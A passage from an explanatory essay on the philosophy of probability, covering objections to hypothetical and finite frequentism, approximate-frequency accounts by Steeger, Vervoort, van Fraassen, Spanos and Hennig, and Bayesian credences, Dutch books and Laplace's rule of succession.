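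His second reason is that there are objective physical facts about the sizes of sets of possibilities, which differ from coin to coin. For a bent coin, the sequences that begin with heads might have size 2/3, even though a fair coin has exactly the same possible sequences. This size depends on how the coin is bent and always equals its chance of landing heads, so it is very hard to distinguish from that chance. Wilhelm can accept this because he thinks facts about size can stand in for facts about probability, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to define probability without presupposing it.

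Hubert's measure applies to initial states of the universe, so he does not have to choose a new one for each coin. He also points out that what is typical does not depend on the exact measure, as long as it gives size zero to every set of zero ordinary volume. That is enough for endless series, where the exceptions have zero volume. In a finite series the exceptions have a small but positive volume, and a measure concentrated entirely on them can meet his condition while making them typical. We could require that a measure never exceed the ordinary volume by a factor of more than 1,000, so that a set of volume 10⁻⁶ has size at most 10⁻³. But the natural reason for excluding the concentrated measures is that we do not expect the universe to have begun in so special a state.

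That expectation does not follow from the size of a set, any more than it followed from the mass of the labelled iron. To predict a frequency from typicality, we need a further principle that we should expect what is typical, just as Cournot's principle is that we should expect events of high probability. Hubert does gain something, because he can derive graded probabilities such as 0.3 from a measure that he uses directly only to identify negligible sets. But he needs "negligible" to mean that we should not expect the actual universe to be in the set, and this is what we ordinarily mean by calling something very improbable.

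## What would happen if the trials went on for ever

Nobody tosses a coin forever, so hypothetical frequentists have to define a coin's probability of heads by tosses that never take place. Their definition is a biconditional:

The probability of heads is p if and only if the relative frequency of heads would converge to p in an endless series of tosses.

The same form covers other attributes and reference classes. It allows a coin that is tossed once and then melted down to have a probability of 1/2, because the coin's actual record no longer matters. But it assumes that an endless series of tosses would have exactly one limit.

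Hájek objects that we would have to imagine "utterly bizarre" worlds, in which coins and the people who toss them last forever, or in which each toss takes less time than the one before. Vervoort replies that physicists routinely define quantities, such as the strength of a field, by what a measurement would find in ideal conditions that nobody can produce. This reply is fair, since the laws of mechanics give a single answer to how fast a block would slide down a frictionless slope, even though nobody can build one. The frequentist also needs a single answer to how often a coin would land heads if it were tossed forever.

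### Tosses that never happen

Jeffrey (1977) argued in *Mises redux* that there is no fact about how a coin would have landed on a toss that never took place. A glass that nobody drops can still be fragile, because its structure and the laws of physics determine that it would break if dropped. But if a coin really could land either way, nothing determines whether the missing toss would have been heads or tails. The same is true of every later toss, so there is no series that the coin would have produced.

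A frequentist can accept this and still insist that there is a fact about the limit. Suppose an urn contains only red balls. There may be no fact about which ball you would have drawn, but it would certainly have been red. Likewise, if every series the coin might have produced has the limit 1/2, then the limit would have been 1/2. Jeffrey's argument therefore doesn't refute the definition by itself, but it shows that the frequentist has to make the strong assumption that all these series have the same limit.

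Hubert appeals to physics instead. He assumes a deterministic world and holds that claims about merely possible tosses can be true because of its laws. If we specify the exact speed and spin of each toss, the laws determine how the coin would land. But "if someone tossed the coin forever" specifies neither, and different speeds and spins produce different series. His definition therefore refers to nearly all initial states of the universe rather than all of them.

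### A coin on a train

If 471 of 1,000 tosses land heads, the relative frequency of heads is 0.471 whatever order we list them in. In an infinite series, the order can change the limit. Hájek imagines someone tossing a coin on a train that shuttles along an east-west track. In order of time, the results are HHTHHTHHT…, and the relative frequency of heads has a limit of 2/3. Listed from west to east, the same results are HTHTHT…, and the limit is 1/2.

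It may seem impossible for the same tosses to form both patterns, since the first has two heads for every tail. But we can number places along the track from the west and put the heads at the odd numbers and the tails at the even ones:

| Toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | H | H | T | H | H | T | H | H | T |
| Place | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 9 | 11 | 6 |

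Every place eventually gets exactly one toss. After 3,000 tosses, heads and tails alternate across the first 2,000 places, with 1,000 of each, and another 1,000 heads lie further east with gaps between them. The train later fills those gaps with tails, but by then it has left more heads further east.

Any series with infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails can be rearranged so that the relative frequency of heads has any limit from 0 to 1. For a limit of 9/10, we take nine heads, then one tail, and repeat, which we can do forever because there are infinitely many of each.

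Vervoort objects that the series is perfectly periodic, so there must be a mechanism that makes the coin land heads when the train moves east and tails when it moves west. This is not a strong objection, because we can replace both patterns with collectives. One collective, with limit 2/3, gives the order in time, and another, with limit 1/2, gives the order in place. The first head in time goes at the first place where the second collective has a head, the second head goes at the next such place, and the tails follow the same rule. Both sequences are now disordered, but their limits still differ.

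His other, better objection is that probabilities belong to real experimental series, in which results follow one another in time, so we should not rearrange them by place. Hubert adds that the order of one coin's tosses is objective even in relativity, because observers disagree about the order of two events only if no signal could travel from one to the other. A frequentist can therefore add "in order of time" to the definition.

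This works for a single coin, but the members of many reference classes, such as radium atoms, are scattered through space. Suppose that, for every whole number n, two people each test an atom n/2 years from now. The person n light-years to our east sees a decay, and the person n light-years to our west does not. No signal could connect any two of these tests. In our order of time, the frequency of decay has a limit of 1/2. But for an observer who passes us now, travelling east at a quarter of the speed of light, the eastern tests come three times as often as the western ones, so the limit is 3/4. Relativity gives no reason to prefer either order. Because the limit depends on the order, the definition cannot cover every class of trials.

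### No limit, or the wrong one

A fair coin could also land HT HHTT HHHHTTTT…, where each block of heads is twice as long as the previous block of heads and is followed by an equally long block of tails. The frequency of heads is exactly 1/2 at the end of each block of tails. At the ends of the blocks of heads it is 1, 3/4, 7/10, 15/22 and so on, approaching 2/3. It therefore swings between 1/2 and about 2/3 forever and has no limit. The first six results, HTHHTT, have a probability of 1/64, the same as any other sequence of six results. Every longer opening is also as probable as any other sequence of the same length.

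According to Vervoort, a frequency that does not settle is a sign that someone has not held the conditions fixed. If a physicist's readings of a magnetic field jump from 0.5 to 0.7 tesla, she looks for a change in the surroundings or a fault in the instrument. That is sensible in a laboratory, but Vervoort also says that conditions count as identical insofar as stable frequencies emerge from them. Any frequency that failed to settle would then show that the conditions were not identical. This makes it true by definition that frequencies settle under identical conditions, although he had presented their stability as one of the best-confirmed facts of science.

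A fair coin might also land heads every time. That series has a limit, but the limit is 1. A frequentist could reply that a coin which really did this forever would not be fair. The difficulty, however, already arises for an ordinary coin that nobody tosses forever:

1. The coin's probability of heads is 1/2.
2. If someone tossed it forever, it might land heads every time.
3. If it might do that, then it is not true that its limiting frequency would be 1/2.

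The third claim relies on the ordinary meaning of "might" and "would". If a woman might lose a raffle if she entered it, then it is not true that she would win. Together, the three claims contradict the definition, because the coin has a probability of 1/2 but it is not true that its limiting relative frequency would be 1/2.

A frequentist could deny the second claim by saying that an endless run of heads is too improbable to be possible. But every other particular series of fair tosses is equally improbable, and one of them would have to occur. Pruss (2012), in *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments*, thinks that frequentists can accept series with no limit or the wrong limit because they arise only with probability zero. That reply takes "probability zero" from the strong law, so it relies on the notion of probability that the definition was supposed to explain.

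Unless there is a better reply, this argument refutes the biconditional. It applies even to a fair coin tossed repeatedly under stable conditions, so it does not depend on an unusual class of trials or an odd way of ordering them.

### The nearest possible worlds

One reply uses David Lewis's account of conditionals about what would have happened. Roughly, "if someone had dropped the glass, it would have broken" is true if the glass breaks in all the possible worlds most like ours in which someone drops it. A frequentist could say that worlds where a fair coin always lands heads are very unlike ours, and that the limit is 1/2 in all the worlds most like ours in which the tossing never ends. The second claim above would then be false.

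It is hard to see why the other worlds would be remote. A world in which the coin keeps landing heads can match ours exactly until the first extra toss, and the laws of nature allow heads on every toss after that. Perhaps such a regular series is freakish enough to count as a large difference, but a fair coin might also produce a disordered series in which the relative frequency of heads tends to 0.6, and that doesn't look freakish at all.

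Choosing the nearest possible worlds by their similarity to the coin's actual record would give the wrong limit. If a fair coin has landed heads 471 times in 1,000 tosses, the worlds that best continue its record have a limiting frequency of 0.471, not 1/2. If it was tossed only once and landed heads, it always lands heads in those worlds. The frequentist could get the right limit by requiring the nearest worlds to match the coin's actual chance of heads, but the limit could not then be used to define that chance, because the chance would already determine which limit counts.

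Robert Stalnaker's rival account assumes a single nearest world, so exactly one series would have occurred. Nothing about the coin determines which world that is, so the claim that the limit would be 1/2 is at best indeterminate, but a definition needs that claim to be true.

### Only collectives count

A frequentist might instead follow von Mises and admit only collectives. This rules out HT HHTT HHHHTTTT…, which has no limit, and HTHTHT…, which is too orderly. But it does not rule out wrong limits. The series HHHH… is a collective, because every infinite selection from it contains only heads. THHHH… is also a collective, because a selection from it can include at most one tail.

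Even if we excluded these two as degenerate, there would still be collectives with every limit between 0 and 1, and a fair coin might produce any of them. Requiring endless tossing to yield a collective also adds to the frequentist's burden, because it must then be true that the coin would not land HTHTHT… forever, although it might.

### A lottery and a pair of coins

Even if we had a definite endless series, its limiting frequencies might break the rules of probability. Imagine a lottery with infinitely many tickets, in which ticket 1 comes up on the first day, ticket 2 on the second, and so on. After N days, ticket 7 has come up at most once, so its relative frequency is at most 1/N, and its limit is 0. The same is true of every other ticket. But one ticket or another comes up every day, so the frequency of that event is 1. Countable additivity requires this 1 to equal 0 + 0 + 0 + …, which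 is 0. Van Fraassen (1977) gives essentially this example in *Relative Frequencies*, with events that happen on one day only.

This is a problem only if probabilities have to be countably additive, which Bruno de Finetti denied. In *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles*, Surace (2026) derives rules for probability from principles about assigning values to statements, and obtains additivity only for finitely many alternatives. A frequentist may therefore be content with the finite rule. But the usual proof of the strong law relies on countable additivity, so a frequentist who gives it up can no longer use that proof to dismiss sequences whose relative frequencies have no limit or the wrong one.

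Van Fraassen also reports an example, due to Rubin, in which two events have limits but their conjunction has none. It is easy to restate with two coins. The first lands THTHTH… forever. Divide the tosses into blocks that end at tosses 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on. In the first, third, fifth and every later odd-numbered block, the second coin lands the same way as the first. In the other blocks it lands the opposite way. Each coin therefore lands heads on exactly half the tosses in every block, and both have a limiting frequency of 1/2. But they land heads together only in the odd-numbered blocks:

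| Tosses so far | Both coins heads | Relative frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.188 |
| 32 | 11 | 0.344 |
| 64 | 11 | 0.172 |
| 128 | 43 | 0.336 |

Two events can each have a limiting frequency while the frequency with which both occur swings between about 1/6 and 1/3 forever. In Kolmogorov's theory, however, if two events have probabilities, so does the event that both occur.

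One could weaken the theory here too, by not requiring a probability for every such conjunction. *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* (2014) argues that this requirement is too restrictive, because finite additivity concerns only events that cannot occur together. That is reasonable as mathematics, but anyone betting on two heads wants to know the probability of getting both. Von Mises could correctly reply that the two coins together do not form a collective, since the relative frequency of "both heads" has no limit, but the bettor would still not have a probability.

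Pruss proposes a repair for trials whose results are real numbers, such as the positions of darts landing on a line one metre long. His version of frequentism uses limiting frequencies only for intervals, such as from 20 to 30 centimetres. If these frequencies agree with a countably additive measure, that measure is unique and gives the probabilities of all the more complicated sets. The infinite lottery then has no probabilities, because no countably additive measure can give 0 to every finite run of tickets and 1 to the set of all tickets.

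This repair still leaves some sets whose probability and limiting frequency differ. Even if every interval's limiting frequency equals its length in metres, the set of points actually hit has probability 0 but frequency 1, as in van Fraassen's example of the bullets. *Are There Testable Discrete Poincaré Invariant Physical Theories?* (2018) finds the same mismatch in the gaps between points scattered at random, and raises it as an objection to physicists who take "the probability is p" to mean only that the limiting frequency is p. Pruss himself calls the reliance on intervals the big philosophical problem with his proposal. If probabilities are simply frequencies, it is unclear why the frequencies for intervals should take precedence over the others.

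Van Fraassen proves that for any countable list of events whose probabilities obey Kolmogorov's axioms, there is a single endless series in which every event on the list has a limiting frequency equal to its probability. The list can include all the finite conjunctions of its members, so Rubin's problem does not arise. Since a language has only countably many expressions, the list could contain every event a scientist can name. The failures of additivity and closure therefore limit which events a frequentist can handle at once, but they do not show that frequencies are useless as probabilities. Still, van Fraassen proves only that such a series exists, not that the coins or darts would produce it.

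### Events that nobody can repeat

Cosmologists can ask how probable it is that the universe will expand forever. A coin tossed once could have been tossed again, but the universe includes everything that ever happens, so it is not clear what a second trial would be. If a second trial is impossible, the definition gives endless expansion contradictory probabilities. On Lewis's account, a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition is true whatever follows, so it would be true both that the limiting frequency of endless expansion would be 0.2 and that it would be 0.9.

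A frequentist can avoid this by adding that only repeatable events have probabilities. Von Mises applied this restriction to winning a battle, and Vervoort applies it to a dictator starting a world war. Because there is no experiment to repeat, Vervoort allows people to give the war a subjective likelihood but not a probability in the scientific sense.

Restricting the definition to repeatable events is consistent, and an unrepeatable event doesn't refute it the way a fair coin that might always land heads does. But the restriction means that frequentism cannot be a complete account of what people mean by probability.

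Hubert thinks that those who want more also face a problem. Suppose two coins have probabilities of heads of 0.4 and 0.6, and somebody tosses each once and then destroys it. A gambler may be able to use the two numbers to decide how to bet, but Hubert asks what we learn from them about the tosses themselves.

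## Frequentism without a real infinity

Many scientists would reply that frequentists never meant the infinite series literally. Physicists calculate with frictionless planes and infinitely large volumes of gas, and nobody objects that these don't exist. An infinite series of tosses could likewise be a convenient idealization of a long finite one. Whether this defence works depends on what the infinite series is used for.

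### Limits without an infinite object

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, separates two practices that scientists often confuse. An approximation is an inexact description of the real system. An idealisation is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the real one. When a stone falls through thin air, its speed after t seconds is at first very nearly gt, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Saying that its speed is gt is an approximation. An imaginary second stone that falls through a vacuum at exactly gt is an idealisation. Both work in this case, and a frictionless plane is an equally unproblematic idealisation.

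Not every limit has an imaginary system of this kind. A sphere of radius r has surface area 4πr² and volume 4πr³/3, so its ratio of surface to volume is 3/r, which tends to zero as the sphere grows. When r is 3 million the ratio is 0.000001, so zero is a good approximation for a very large sphere. But there is no infinite sphere with a ratio of exactly zero, because the points on its surface would have to be infinitely far from its centre, and no two points in space are infinitely far apart.

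In other cases the infinite object exists, but we can't safely infer the properties of finite objects from it. As we stretch a sphere of radius 1 in one direction, it becomes a longer and longer ellipsoid whose ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The ellipsoid itself approaches an infinitely long cylinder, whose ratio is 2. A capsule, which is a cylinder with rounded ends, approaches the same infinite cylinder as it lengthens, and its ratio does approach 2. So we can't infer the ratio of a long shape from the infinite cylinder, because the ratio depends on how the shape grew. Similarly, the limiting frequency in an infinite collection of tosses depends on the order in which we count them.

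### A limit that describes a finite record

Steeger (2022), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, concludes that frequentists should keep the limiting number and forget about the endless tossing. In this version, an attribute A has probability p within a finite class B exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- p is the limiting frequency of A in an infinite sequence chosen to represent B, and
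- p approximates the actual relative frequency of A in B, to within some tolerance ε.

The infinite sequence is only a mathematical list of results, not a prediction of what the coin would do. Steeger requires the relative frequencies in it to have limits but drops von Mises's requirement of disorder, so HTHTHT… is allowed.

Suppose a coin lands heads 471 times in 1,000 tosses, and the tolerance for the difference between the limit and the actual frequency is 0.05. A limit of 1/2 differs from the actual frequency by 0.029, so 1/2 qualifies as the probability of heads. It still qualifies if somebody then melts the coin down, even though the coin might otherwise have landed heads forever and there is no fact about toss 1,001.

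The definition also allows irrational probabilities. If 850 of 1,000 electrons give "up" along the tilted axis, the quantum value (2 + √2)/4 is well within 0.05 of the frequency. This is an improvement on strict finite frequentism, which allowed only 850/1,000.

The objection from ordering is also much weaker here. In Hájek's example of the coin on the train, 3,000 tosses produce 2,000 heads. The frequency is 2/3 in any order, so a limit of 2/3 approximates it and a limit of 1/2 does not. Steeger concludes more generally that the dependence on order is a reason to distrust the infinite series as a model of a finite one, but not a reason to stop using its limit as a description.

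This works less well for the radium atoms scattered through space. Observers in relative motion will agree about the frequency of decay in any finite list of tests. But if the class is "all the tests made so far", they will disagree about which tests belong to it, and one may find a frequency near 1/2 where another finds 3/4. They can resolve this by specifying which tests count, for example all those within 1,000 light-years of the Earth. This replaces the problem of ordering with the problem of choosing a reference class, which finite frequentists already had.

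### Who sets the tolerance?

Norton doubts that a single standard of accuracy suits every case, since an error of 10% may be excellent for one purpose and terrible for another. This matters little in most of physics, but in Steeger's definition the tolerance helps to determine what the probability is. With 471 heads in 1,000 tosses and a tolerance of 0.05, every number from 0.421 to 0.521 is close enough, so the frequency alone doesn't favour 0.5 over 0.5001. Steeger uses the physical set-up to narrow the choice, so that the coin's symmetry favours 1/2, and leaves the rest to convention.

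A change of tolerance can also change the probability. In 2007, the mathematician Persi Diaconis and two colleagues argued, from the mechanics of tossing and from extensive trials, that a coin lands the same way up as it started about 51% of the time. We can still give "same way up" a probability of 1/2 with a tolerance of 0.05, but not with a tolerance below 0.01 and a quarter of a million tosses. The probability changes because we require more accuracy, even though the coin is the same. That would be very odd if a probability were a property of the coin, but Steeger accepts it because, on this view, probabilities are only approximate descriptions.

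A fixed tolerance also gives bad results for short series. If we toss a coin ten times and keep the tolerance at 0.05, 1/2 qualifies only if exactly five tosses land heads, which happens with a fair coin about a quarter of the time. The tolerance should be wider for shorter series. Steeger suggests using the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)/N) for N trials, because the frequency seldom differs from p by more than three times this amount. For a fair coin, three standard deviations are 0.047 for 1,000 tosses and 0.47 for ten.

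But "seldom" comes from the probability calculus. Steeger interprets it as a frequency in series of series, and considers the resulting circularity virtuous because it shows the theory is self-consistent. Perhaps it does, but the definition still excludes results that a fair coin can produce. If the coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, its probability of heads is not 1/2 under this definition. Hájek objected that finite frequentists don't allow for frequencies that are misleading evidence, and the tolerance allows only for slightly misleading ones.

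A coin tossed only once has a frequency of heads of 0 or 1, so 1/2 qualifies as its probability only if the tolerance is 1/2, which is far too wide. For such a coin, Steeger appeals to what would have happened if somebody had tossed it a large but finite number of times, which no longer requires a coin that can be tossed forever. However, a fair coin tossed 1,000 times might land heads every time, so it is not strictly true that its frequency would have been close to 1/2, and this objection does not depend on infinity.

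### Vervoort's stated precision

Vervoort, in his version of September 2026, takes the infinite sequence out of the basic definition. To find a probability, on his account, we

1. specify the conditions of a repeatable experiment, including the object under test, whatever starts each trial and whatever registers the result;
2. repeat the experiment n times and check that the relative frequency of each result stabilises, which means that it stays within a stated precision δ of some constant number;
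3. take the relative frequency as the probability, to within δ, provided that n is large enough for that precision.

If the frequencies do not stabilise, the results have no probability. The precision is typically about 1/√n, or roughly 0.03 for 1,000 trials and 0.01 for 10,000.

The second step excludes a good deal. Vervoort describes experiments in which oil droplets bounce across a vibrating oil bath so fast that they seem to walk. The physicists could measure how often a droplet passed through a given region, but only after weeks or months of work to find the right conditions. If the vibration or the droplet's size is slightly wrong, the droplet moves erratically or the oil absorbs it. The number of patients in a hospital ward also varies unpredictably, but a new vaccine may shift the frequencies halfway through the count, so Vervoort calls such figures "quasi-probabilities". He is more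 lenient with the weather, because its frequencies drift so slowly as the climate changes that they may be stable enough for a rough precision.

It is not clear how long a frequency has to stay within δ. If it must do so for all later trials, however many there are, the definition again requires an infinite series, and no record can show that the condition holds. If it must do so only for the trials that somebody makes, this is finite frequentism with a test of stability added, and the probability of heads may be 0.471 after 1,000 tosses and 0.493 after 10,000.

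For anyone who wants a single exact number, Vervoort allows δ to go to zero and n to infinity. This restores von Mises's limit, which Vervoort considers as harmless as the idealised measurements by which physicists define a field. He also holds that an untested system can have a probability if someone could in principle test it. His definition therefore relies on claims about what would have happened, except for experiments that people have already repeated many times.

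### Does experience show that frequencies converge?

According to Vervoort, overwhelming data show that frequencies approach fixed numbers in the way the definition of a limit requires. He adds that experience never confirms any law of nature with certainty. That is true, and it would be unfair to hold frequentists to a stricter standard of proof than chemists.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Toss number n + 1 can change the relative frequency by at most 1/(n + 1), so after 10,000 tosses no single toss can move it by as much as 0.0001. A graph of the frequency therefore becomes smoother as the tosses continue, whatever their results. It does so even if heads and tails come in alternating blocks, each twice as long as the last, in which case the frequency has no limit.

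Comparing separate stretches of the series is more informative. For a fair coin, the frequencies of heads in two stretches of 10,000 tosses usually differ by less than 0.01. In the series of doubling blocks, whole stretches of 10,000 are eventually all heads or all tails. Ordinary coins pass this test, although they could have failed it.

We observe frequencies only over finite stretches of tosses, and no finite record could refute the claim that a coin's frequency has a limit. The law that copper conducts electricity also goes beyond the evidence, but a single piece of copper that did not conduct would refute it. Experience can support the claim about the limit indirectly, as part of a theory on which the tosses are independent and have a constant probability of heads. That theory predicts how much the frequency will vary between separate stretches, and it implies that a limit exists with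 probability 1. Because the theory already contains probabilities, a frequentist cannot use it to explain what probabilities are.

Experience confirms that long finite series produced in the same way have similar frequencies, which is a good reason to prefer a stated precision to a limit. The discovery also doesn't depend on Vervoort's circular definition of identical conditions, because the physicists can write down the vibration and the size of the droplet, and another laboratory can check whether those settings give the same frequencies.

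### Possible worlds and repeatable models

Van Fraassen, who proved that limiting frequencies can break the rules of probability, still agreed with Reichenbach that statistical theories are about actual frequencies. He proposed that such a theory describes a family of possible worlds, each with its own long run of events. If the theory gives a coin a 1/2 probability of heads, the family includes a world in which that coin always lands heads. Someone who accepts the theory denies that our world is that one. She believes that the events people actually describe and count have frequencies equal to their probabilities, but she need not believe in the other worlds or in a hidden tendency inside the coin.

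Van Fraassen can therefore say that the coin might always land heads but won't. He compares this to "I am here", which is true whenever anyone says it, although the speaker could have been somewhere else. His account avoids the contradiction that defeated hypothetical frequentism, because it does not define the probability by what would happen in an imaginary series.

However, his view requires a great deal of the actual world. In a note, he applies it to all the tosses of all coins, which are probably finite, and says that our belief is false unless exactly half of them land heads. He calls the example simple and schematic, and he should not mean it literally. If there are a trillion tosses, the ordinary calculation gives an exact half a probability of less than one in a million, so anyone who accepted the theory would have to expect her belief to be false. He could require only an approximate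 match, but he would then need a tolerance as well.

Spanos applies the idea of repetition to a statistical model instead of the coin itself. The model specifies a mechanism that could have produced the data. The simplest model of a coin makes the tosses independent and gives heads the same probability θ each time. Spanos uses "the long run" to mean that this mechanism is repeatable in principle. A computer can use it to generate 10,000 artificial series of 100 tosses each almost instantly, and we can count how often any event occurs in them. The trials don't have to be alike. A model may include a trend, or let each result depend on the one before, as long as some of its parameters stay constant.

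He also argues that the problem of single events disappears, since the model gives heads on the next toss a probability of θ. This is mathematically correct, but if θ means a frequency in repetitions of the mechanism, then a statement about the next toss is a statement about those repetitions. The artificial series don't help here, because somebody has to choose θ before the computer can generate them. Only tests on the actual tosses can show whether the coin resembles the model.

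### Models as tools for thinking

In *Frequentism-as-model*, Hennig (2020) gives up the claim that the model is true. A probability is still a limiting frequency in endless repetition, but the repetition takes place only in the model. A statistician temporarily thinks about the tosses as if such a process had generated them. When she treats them as identical and independent, she has decided to ignore their differences and connections because they do not matter for her purpose.

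A frequentist can stipulate that the frequency has a limit, as a physicist stipulates that a plane has no friction. Hennig and the statistician Andrew Gelman argued in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* (2015) that most of Hájek's objections concern a belief that these limits really exist. Someone who doesn't hold that belief can ignore those objections.

The imagined process is an idealisation in Norton's sense, and Steeger warns against using infinite series in this way. Hennig avoids the danger because he doesn't use the limit, which no finite record affects, to connect the model with the data. Instead, the statistician uses the probabilities the model gives for finite series to ask whether her data are typical of the model.

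Whether the data fit a model depends partly on the statistician. Suppose a series of coin tosses alternates between 50 tails and 50 heads. For a fair coin, this series is as probable as any other of the same length, but a statistician who worries that each toss may influence the next will count the runs, find far too few, and reject the model. Hennig admits the odd consequence that if she always applies this test, she will never use the fair-coin model for such a series, although the model implies that one could occur.

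Hennig holds to this position even against his co-author, Gelman. Gelman wrote on his blog that a Bayesian's starting probabilities can approximate a true distribution, the frequencies of the unknown quantity across all the problems to which people will apply the model. He said that we will never know this distribution, but that it exists. Hennig replied that he was deliberately not claiming that any such truth exists, and described frequentism as more of a mindset than a reference to objective reality.

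That is a reasonable attitude to many statistical models, but it is less satisfying for radium. Half the atoms in a sample of its most common isotope decay in about 1,600 years, whatever anyone's purposes are, and it is natural to think the model succeeds because it gets something right about radium. Hubert wants to preserve this idea. He concedes that a person has to judge which physical model is suitable, but he holds that claims about idealised repetitions can be true because of the laws of nature.

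### Exact values

The five accounts are consistent with how scientists use frequencies. Scientists repeat an experiment, count the results and compare them with a model. The accounts are harder to reconcile with exact probabilities. For the tilted electron, quantum theory predicts (2 + √2)/4, which is 0.85355 to five places. If a probability is only a description accurate to within 0.01, then 0.8536 is just as good. Yet a physicist would expect about 500 million measurements to begin to favour the quantum value over 0.8536. She assumes that the experiment could show the exact number to be right or wrong, even when she has too little data to do so herself.

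Vervoort seems to agree with her. He writes that a measured frequency equals the "real" or theoretical probability plus or minus an experimental error, and that probabilities govern molecules in a gas even when nobody observes them. But if the measured frequency can be in error, it is not the probability. The real value must be either the limit of a series that nobody will complete or a property of the molecules and their surroundings, for which the frequencies are only evidence.

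## Probability as degree of belief, and what it makes of frequencies

Strict subjectivists deny that a coin has a real probability of heads that the measured frequency could approach. For them a probability is a credence, or degree of belief, so someone who puts the probability of heads at 1/2 is reporting how confident she is. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out such a theory in 1926, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed another in the 1930s. Their followers usually call themselves Bayesians because they use Bayes's theorem to update their credences as evidence comes in.

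A Bayesian can assign a probability to a single event. She can be 50% confident that a coin tossed only once will land heads, or 20% confident that the universe will expand forever, without imagining more tosses or universes. But people can be confident of anything to any degree, so she still has to explain why degrees of belief should obey the probability calculus and what they have to do with how often coins land heads.

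### Bets that lose whatever happens

De Finetti measured credences by bets. A person's credence in an event is p if $p is the price at which she would either buy or sell a bet that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. The measure is imperfect, partly because the winnings may be useless to the winner. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man in Britain bet on the end of the world during the solar eclipse of August 1999 and stood to win a million pounds. Many Bayesians therefore ask only what price a person regards as fair, whether or not she would actually bet.

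The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone whose credences in a statement and in its denial are both 0.51. She will buy a bet that pays $1 on each, for $1.02 in all. Exactly one of the bets wins, so she gets back $1 and loses 2 cents whatever happens. If both credences were 0.49, she would sell the two bets for 98 cents and have to pay out $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and credences that expose their owner to one incoherent. Ramsey saw that credences are incoherent whenever they violate the probability calculus. In 1955 Kemeny and Lehman independently proved the converse, that if a person's prices obey the calculus, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees her a loss.

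The same argument applies to conditional credences, which matter most for learning from experience. Suppose a woman's credence that a coin's first toss will land heads is 0.5, and her credence that the first two tosses will both land heads is 0.3. Her credence in a second head, given a first, should then be 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If it is 0.7 instead, she will pay 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 if both tosses land heads, pays nothing if only the first does, and refunds her 70 cents if the first lands tails. She will also sell a $1 bet on two heads for 30 cents, and a 70-cent bet on tails at the first toss for 35 cents. She has then spent 5 cents more than she has received. She will owe on one of the bets she sold exactly what she collects on the bet she bought, so she loses 5 cents however the coin lands.

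She makes all three bets before the first toss, so they don't show what she should believe after it. Bayesians add a rule called conditionalization. If she sees the first toss land heads, and learns nothing else, her new credence in a second head should be her old conditional credence of 0.6. Bayesians defend this rule with further Dutch books in which she makes some of the bets after the first toss.

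### Hájek's Czech book

Hájek objects that the argument works equally well in reverse. The woman with two credences of 0.51 considers $1.02 a fair price for the pair of bets, whether she is buying or selling. If somebody bought both bets from her, she would collect $1.02, pay out $1 and gain 2 cents whatever happened. Hájek calls this a Czech book. If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to obey the probability calculus, the possibility of a sure gain looks like an equally good reason to violate it. In *Arguments For – Or Against – Probabilism?* he finds the same flaw in three other well-known arguments that credences should obey the calculus.

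He also repairs this one by assuming, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that people accept bets they consider fair or better than fair. A woman with coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would then buy the two bets for 49 cents each and gain 2 cents for certain. Under this assumption, only people with incoherent credences are open to a sure loss, even though everyone can make a sure gain.

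It remains unclear why a loss that may never happen should matter, since an incoherent person can refuse to bet. Hájek, in an essay also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, points out that only people who go to Venice can die a painful death there, which is hardly a reason to stay away. Ramsey's own explanation is better. He thought that an incoherent person's choices would depend on how someone described the options to her. The two bets together are worth $1, so a woman whose separate values for them add up to $1.02 has put two prices on the same thing, which is a kind of inconsistency even if she never bets.

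This version still assumes that two bets together are worth the sum of their separate values. Hájek imagines someone who needs the winnings from both to buy a bus ticket, so either bet alone is of little use to her. The assumption is a fair idealisation for people who can already afford the ticket.

### The 1,000 tosses again

A Bayesian can use a finite record without mentioning a limit. Suppose she thinks a coin has some unknown probability θ of landing heads, the same on every toss whatever the results of the others. Before the first toss, she spreads her credence evenly over all values of θ from 0 to 1. This initial distribution is her prior, and it is called uniform because it is even.

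The coin then lands heads 471 times in 1,000 tosses. If θ is the right value, the exact series she saw had a probability of θ⁴⁷¹(1 − θ)⁵²⁹. Bayes's theorem requires her to multiply the credence she gave each value by this number, and then rescale the results so that they again add up to 1. Her credence in heads on the next toss is the average value of θ, weighted by her new credences:

∫θ⁴⁷²(1 − θ)⁵²⁹dθ / ∫θ⁴⁷¹(1 − θ)⁵²⁹dθ,

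where both integrals run from 0 to 1. Since ∫θᵃ(1 − θ)ᵇdθ = a!b!/(a + b + 1)!, nearly everything cancels, and the answer is 472/1,002, or about 0.471. The same steps give (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n tosses, a formula that goes back to Laplace.

Her new credences also cover the limits that a finite record cannot exclude. The record is logically compatible with θ = 0.9, but her credence that θ is 0.9 or more is now below 10⁻²⁵⁰. She is 95% confident that θ lies between 0.440 and 0.502, and Spanos's formula gives the same confidence interval to three decimal places. For a frequentist, the 95% is how often the method produces an interval that contains the true value, whereas for her it is the degree of belief that this coin's θ lies in this interval.

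These answers depend on the prior. Suppose a second woman is fairly sure that coins are fair, and starts as if she had already seen 5,000 heads and 5,000 tails. After the 1,000 tosses, her credence in heads is (471 + 5,000)/(1,000 + 10,000), or about 0.497. A third is certain that the coin came from a box of trick coins, half of which land heads with probability 1/4 and half with probability 3/4. The record fits neither kind well, but it is 3⁵⁸ (nearly 5 × 10²⁷) times as probable with the first kind as with the second. She therefore gives the next head a probability of almost exactly 1/4.

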